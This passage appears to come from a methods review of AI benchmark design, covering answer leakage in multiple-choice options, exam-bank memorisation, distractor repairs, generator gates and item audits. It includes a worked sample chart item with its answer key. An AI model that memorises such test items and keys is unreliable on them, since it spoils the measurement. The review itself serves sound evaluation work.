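In a more direct check, models had to reproduce a hidden distractor. Examiners invent distractors, so a model can't derive their wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of them almost word for word and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%, which suggests some exposure to the bank. On the items whose distractors they could reproduce, neither model was more likely to find the key with the question hidden. Memory of the exam is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, but the evidence doesn't exclude it. The intervals are wide enough to allow an advantage of up to 14 points, and GPT-5.6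 was not among the three models checked.

Some keys may quote the law. A search of 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation found the opening words of 58.0% of the keys and 43.8% of the distractors. In 19.6% of items, it found exactly one of the four options, and that option was the key 65.1% of the time. The study reports that choosing the only option found scores 12.8%, below chance, but this figure gives no credit for the other items. A solver who guessed on those would score about 33%, which is higher than the score of any rule based on length or position. Quotation therefore probably explains some of the leak in the full bank, but far from all of what GPT-5.6 could extract.

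### Replacing the distractors

Another repair keeps the question and the correct answer but replaces the wrong options. For 197 exam items, the study took the new options from the correct answers to other items in the same branch of law, matched for type and length. All four options were then real law, so a solver could no longer pick the only one that sounded like real law. Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 38.6% to 16.8% with the question hidden, but only from 79.2% to 74.6% with it visible.

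With four-option items, an adversary gains much less by inverting the model's choices than by copying them. The study's claim that inversion makes the new set just as exploitable as the old one is therefore exaggerated. Someone who rules out Sonnet's choice on a new item and guesses among the other three will be right (1 − 0.168)/3 = 27.7% of the time, 2.7 points above chance. Copying Sonnet's choices on the original items scores 13.6 points above chance.

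A score well below chance is still a defect, because it means the options contain information about the key. In the study, distractors chosen to resemble the question also resembled one another, so the key became the odd one out. A trained solver might learn to look for the odd one out. Choosing distractors that resembled the key reversed the pattern instead of removing it. Borrowing distractors worked better in the driving study, where every option came from one short list of manoeuvres.

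Having a model write new distractors carries a different risk, since Sonnet 4.6 may have ruled out its own distractors more easily than others. Until someone repeats that comparison with more items, it makes sense to generate distractors with a model from a family that the benchmark won't evaluate.

### Options that only point to the stem

The Swiss law questions from the LEXam benchmark avoid the problem because their options only refer to numbered statements in the stem. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% with the question hidden, and 64.2% and 80.8% respectively with it visible.

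The two exams also differ in country, language and authorship, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. A better test would be to rewrite the Ukrainian items in the Swiss style and run the same models on both versions.

For questions about figures, this format can move the leak from the options to the stem. Suppose the catalyst item listed four statements:

- i. R's yield falls by more than 20 points.
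- ii. Q overtakes R.
- iii. S overtakes R.
- iv. R's yield stays level.

The options are "i and ii", "i and iii", "ii and iv" and "iii and iv". Each numeral appears twice, so the options alone don't reveal the answer. But a solver who reads the stem and knows that heat tends to harm catalysts will prefer i to iv, which leaves two options and a 50% chance of guessing correctly without the chart.

### Gates inside the generator

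Gates can also run while a model is still writing the items, so that a rejected draft costs little. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, describe a pipeline of this kind for questions about recordings that last from ten minutes to over two hours. A language model writes each question from a detailed description of the recording. A solver model then answers it three times at each of three levels of access:

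| What the solver receives | When the pipeline discards the item |
|---|---|
| Stem and options | The solver is right at least twice |
| The same, with a transcript of the speech | The solver is right all three times |
| The same, with the detailed description | The solver can't answer it |

When a draft fails at either of the first two levels, a critic model identifies the shortcut the solver used and stores a lesson for the generator. One lesson is to avoid a key that repeats the stem's wording. As lessons accumulated, the share of drafts that passed the solver rose from about 8% to 12%.

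Only about 8% of candidates passed all the automatic checks, including one that compared the cited evidence with the audio. The rate was 29% for perception questions and 5% for reasoning questions. The solver could guess the answers to 41% of the reasoning questions it received using only the stem and options, so adding inference doesn't make a question depend on its source.

Even so, GPT-5.4 scored 40.9% on the 1,080 finished four-option questions without the audio or a transcript. Three of the audio models scored lower than that with the recordings. The first gate was fairly lenient, since an item that the solver guesses correctly half the time has a 50% chance of passing. GPT-5.4 may also use cues that the solver did not, as GPT-5.6 did in the judges' exam.

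Huang and colleagues brought scores without the audio closer to chance by writing questions about sounds they had added or altered themselves. Three linked questions ask how often and where the change occurs, what the speakers are discussing at that point, and how this relates to another part of the recording. A model earns a third of a mark for each correct answer before its first mistake, so guessing on four-option questions earns (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64)/3 = 10.9% on average. GPT-5.4 scored 10.4% without the audio and 12.6% with a transcript of the speech, while the best audio model scored 29.0%.

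The chain score withholds credit for the shortcut but doesn't remove it from the question. Five leading audio models answered the second question correctly 48.1% of the time when they had located the change and 44.9% when they hadn't, so they could evidently answer it without the first step.

Gates vary greatly in strictness. In *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about tutoring videos, two models from different vendors answered each question from the stem and options alone. When both were right, the pipeline rewrote the question only if they also identified leaked evidence or weak distractors. Without the video, both models still answer 442 of the 1,322 questions in the final set correctly (33%, where independent guessing predicts 6%), and their average score is 56%. Experts who audited 360 questions accepted 94.4% of them unchanged, so expert approval did not show that the questions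 needed the video.

*SLU-2K* (2026), a benchmark on sign language translation, retests a guessable question with new distractors before discarding it. This saves some good questions but gives bad ones another chance to pass by luck. If a solver is right 70% of the time on a guessable question and the new distractors are no better, the question's chance of passing rises from 30% to 51%. The pipeline therefore also tests the surviving questions with a second model.

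Generated questions can be hard to answer without their supporting context. In *SciCustom* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22%, close to chance, on 500 generated science questions when it saw only the options and a simplified question. This result covers one model, and simplifying the question may also have removed clues that a solver would normally have.

*Beyond BLEU* (2026), also on sign language translation, uses a human judge to check its gate. The judge first tries each surviving item without the passage, and any item the judge can answer counts as one the gate missed. The judge then answers again with the passage but still without the answer key, which tests whether the key is right.

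### Rewriting an item until a model fails

A generator can try to repair a guessable item instead of rejecting it. For MicroVQA, Burgess and colleagues first improved the prompt that turned biologists' questions into multiple-choice items, using 50 handwritten items as examples. This raised the average length of the distractors from 46% to 87% of the correct answer's length. But models still scored about 80% with the images, and many items remained easy to answer without them.

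The researchers then used a rewriting agent called RefineBot. One model answers the item without the image and, if it is right, explains how. A second model rewrites the stem and distractors to block that strategy, and a third checks that the question and key still mean the same. In one item, RefineBot changed "eye-ball shaped" features in a microscope image to "spherical" ones and replaced the distractors with other things that could look round. The loop continues until GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get the item wrong. If repeated attempts fail, the earlier version stays in the benchmark. The biologist who wrote the original question checks the result.

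| Model | Before RefineBot, with images | After, with images | After, without images | After, options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.6% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 51.7% | 46.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.1% | 51.1% | 47.2% | 36.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 80.1% | 49.8% | 46.3% | 36.7% |

Chance accuracy is 22.0%. Rewriting made the items much harder, but adding the images still raised these four models' accuracy by only about 4 to 6 points, roughly the same gain as on the first drafts. A large drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a rewrite made the figure necessary.

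Burgess and colleagues reply that the models of the time were bad at reading microscope images, and that half of the 30 errors their experts examined were perception errors. Later results support them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.7 points higher on the same benchmark with the images than without them, so being able to read the images does help on many of the rewritten items. But other recent models still score around 44% without the images, so RefineBot left many shortcuts in place.

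Scores fell slightly more for the models used in the rewriting than for most others. GPT-4o lost 41% of its score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, compared with 35% for o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Pixtral Large lost 38% even though it wasn't used in the rewriting, so any bias against the models that were is probably small.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Beyond Words*, applied a similar loop to figures from materials science papers and added a second stage. A model first tries each question without the figure, and an agent rewrites the question if the model succeeds. The model then tries again with the figure's caption, which catches questions that only paraphrase the caption. This second test suits machine-written chart questions because captions are often the generator's main source.

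GPT-4o's score with the figures fell from 78.8% to 67.8% after the first stage and to 48.3% after the second. Five other models showed similar drops. As with MicroVQA, this shows that the questions became harder, but not necessarily more dependent on the figure. The second stage allows larger changes, since the new question only has to follow the same chain of reasoning. Two experts checked a random 20% of the questions.

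The pipeline also limited what the benchmark covers. Of its 1,325 questions, 950 ask about causes and only 7 ask for quantities. Wu and colleagues explain that each chain of reasoning had to end in a material's performance, which figures with explicit numbers rarely show. In one of their examples, binding energy is high in three of the four options, which differ in why this helps a catalyst break down ammonia. A plot of binding energy could rule out the fourth option, but choosing among the other three requires knowledge of chemistry.

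Some pipelines check only whether the figure is sufficient to answer the question. For *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), GPT-4o wrote questions about scientific figures, and Mistral Large 3 checked that each was answerable from the image, clear and visually grounded. As with the chest X-ray questions, these criteria don't rule out a question whose text gives away the answer.

### What each repair costs

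| Repair | What it removes | What it costs | What it may introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Items that the gate models can guess | A third of the judges' exam; most new drafts in LongAudioSpan | Bias against models like the gate; a larger share of wrong keys |
| Rewriting | Cues that the tested model reports using | An expert check of every item | Vague stems, second correct answers, difficulty unrelated to the figure |
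| Borrowing distractors | Differences in style between key and distractors | Questions whose answers don't fit other items | A key that is the odd one out |
| Pointer-style options | Claims that a solver can judge from the options | Questions that don't divide into statements | Statements in the stem that give the answer away |
| Open answers | Cues in the options and most lucky guesses | Often about half of existing questions, unless someone rewrites them | Grading errors |

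Open answers look like the best default for new questions about charts. Many such questions ask for a number or a name, which a program can grade, and a generator can avoid questions that need answer options. For HumanSightBench, which asks short-answer questions about everyday images, Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly. In a separate step afterwards, they removed questions that were too easy for models, so they never treated a model's failure as evidence that a question was sound.

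None of these repairs stops a solver from copying the order of a legend. That requires a change to the figure.

### Auditing the catalyst item

An audit should start with the checks that need only one item and little work. For the original catalyst item, the audit might go as follows.

| Check, in order | Finding | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A reviewer answers from the chart before seeing the key | C is right, but the chart shows no cause | Delete "as heat deactivates the catalyst" |
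| 2. A script compares the options | C is the longest and the only one with numbers | Shorten it to "It falls steeply, and Q overtakes it" |
| 3. Models answer with the options and the legend reordered | The item survives, but a solver who copies the legend fails the ranking variant | Randomise legend order across the benchmark |
| 4. Models answer without the chart, with and without the stem | Knowledge about heat still rules out A and B | Write new distractors |
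| 5. Models see the chart and options but no stem | Only C is true of the chart | Use distractors that are true of something else in it |
| 6. Models answer with one curve erased | Without Q, C is still the only option that fits | Ask for a result that depends on both curves |

The last three findings concern the design, so further rewording won't fix them. A replacement could ask, "At 80 °C, by how many percentage points does the yield of the catalyst that overtakes R exceed the yield of R?" The options are 12, 18, 24 and 30. Q overtakes R, and at 80 °C Q yields 72% and R yields 54%, so the answer is 18. Each distractor is another gap on the chart. R is 12 points above P and 24 above S at 80 °C, and 30 above Q at 40 °C.

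The new item has to go through the same checks. Its options have equal length, and knowing about heat doesn't help a solver choose a number. All four gaps exist on the chart, so the picture and options alone don't identify the key. If the auditor erases R, its yield could be 60%, 54%, 48% or 42%, depending on the option, and the rest of the chart doesn't show which is right. If the auditor erases Q instead, its yield could be 66%, 72%, 78% or 84%. In each case, a solver could rule out two options because they match gaps between the remaining curves, so the auditor should compare scores on the erased charts with a guessing rate of 50% rather than 25%.

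The item still has a shortcut, because Q is the only curve above R at 80 °C and a solver can identify it without finding where the lines cross. The item therefore tests two readings and a subtraction, and the benchmark needs a different question to test whether a model can locate a crossing. The correct answer is also the second-lowest number, which does no harm as long as its rank varies across the benchmark. An open-ended version would ask for the number and accept, say, 16 to 20.

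The remaining checks need a few hundred items from the same generator. The auditor trains a text-only probe on them, keeping all questions about the same chart in one cross-validation fold. Then some people, and models that played no part in writing or screening the items, answer the questions without seeing the charts.

A correct answer to the new item can still hide mistakes. A model that misreads Q as 70% and R as 52% also gets 18. In *CrossPanel*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in questions about multi-panel scientific figures. They had GPT-6 Astra compare each response with human-reviewed reference facts to check whether the response identified the right object and conditions, matched the object to its evidence in the other panels, and read or calculated the result correctly.

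Across 15 models, 8.4% to 56.6% of correct answers contained an explicit factual error. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave more correct answers than GPT-5.4 mini (72.1% against 71.3%) but fewer with all the required facts right (57.4% against 62.6%). These figures depend on the judge and on what each model wrote, which may differ from how it reached its answer. They still reveal errors that scoring only the chosen option would miss.

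### Figures to publish with a benchmark

A reader who wants to interpret a score needs to know how much of it a solver could earn by other means. A benchmark of multi-step questions about figures should therefore publish:

- the number of items, figures and options per item, with the chance baseline and standard errors that allow for several questions about one figure;
- the share of keys in each slot and at each numerical rank, and the score from always choosing the longest option;
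- scores for several current models on the full items, without the figure and from the options alone, by question type, with the prompts, test dates and treatment of refusals;
- each model's excess over its position habit when part of the input is hidden;
- a text-only probe's score before and after training on the benchmark;
- scores with the evidence for each step removed, next to the score that guessing or elimination would earn;
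- the number of drafts rejected at each gate, the models and thresholds used, and the share of sound items that the gate would reject by luck;
- the share of keys that reviewers found wrong or ambiguous, and whether they answered before seeing the key;
- scores on an open version of the same questions, where one exists, with the grader's error rate;
- the share of correct answers whose stated evidence contradicts the figure.

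Scores measured without the figure need updating when stronger models appear, because these models may be able to use shortcuts that earlier ones could not.
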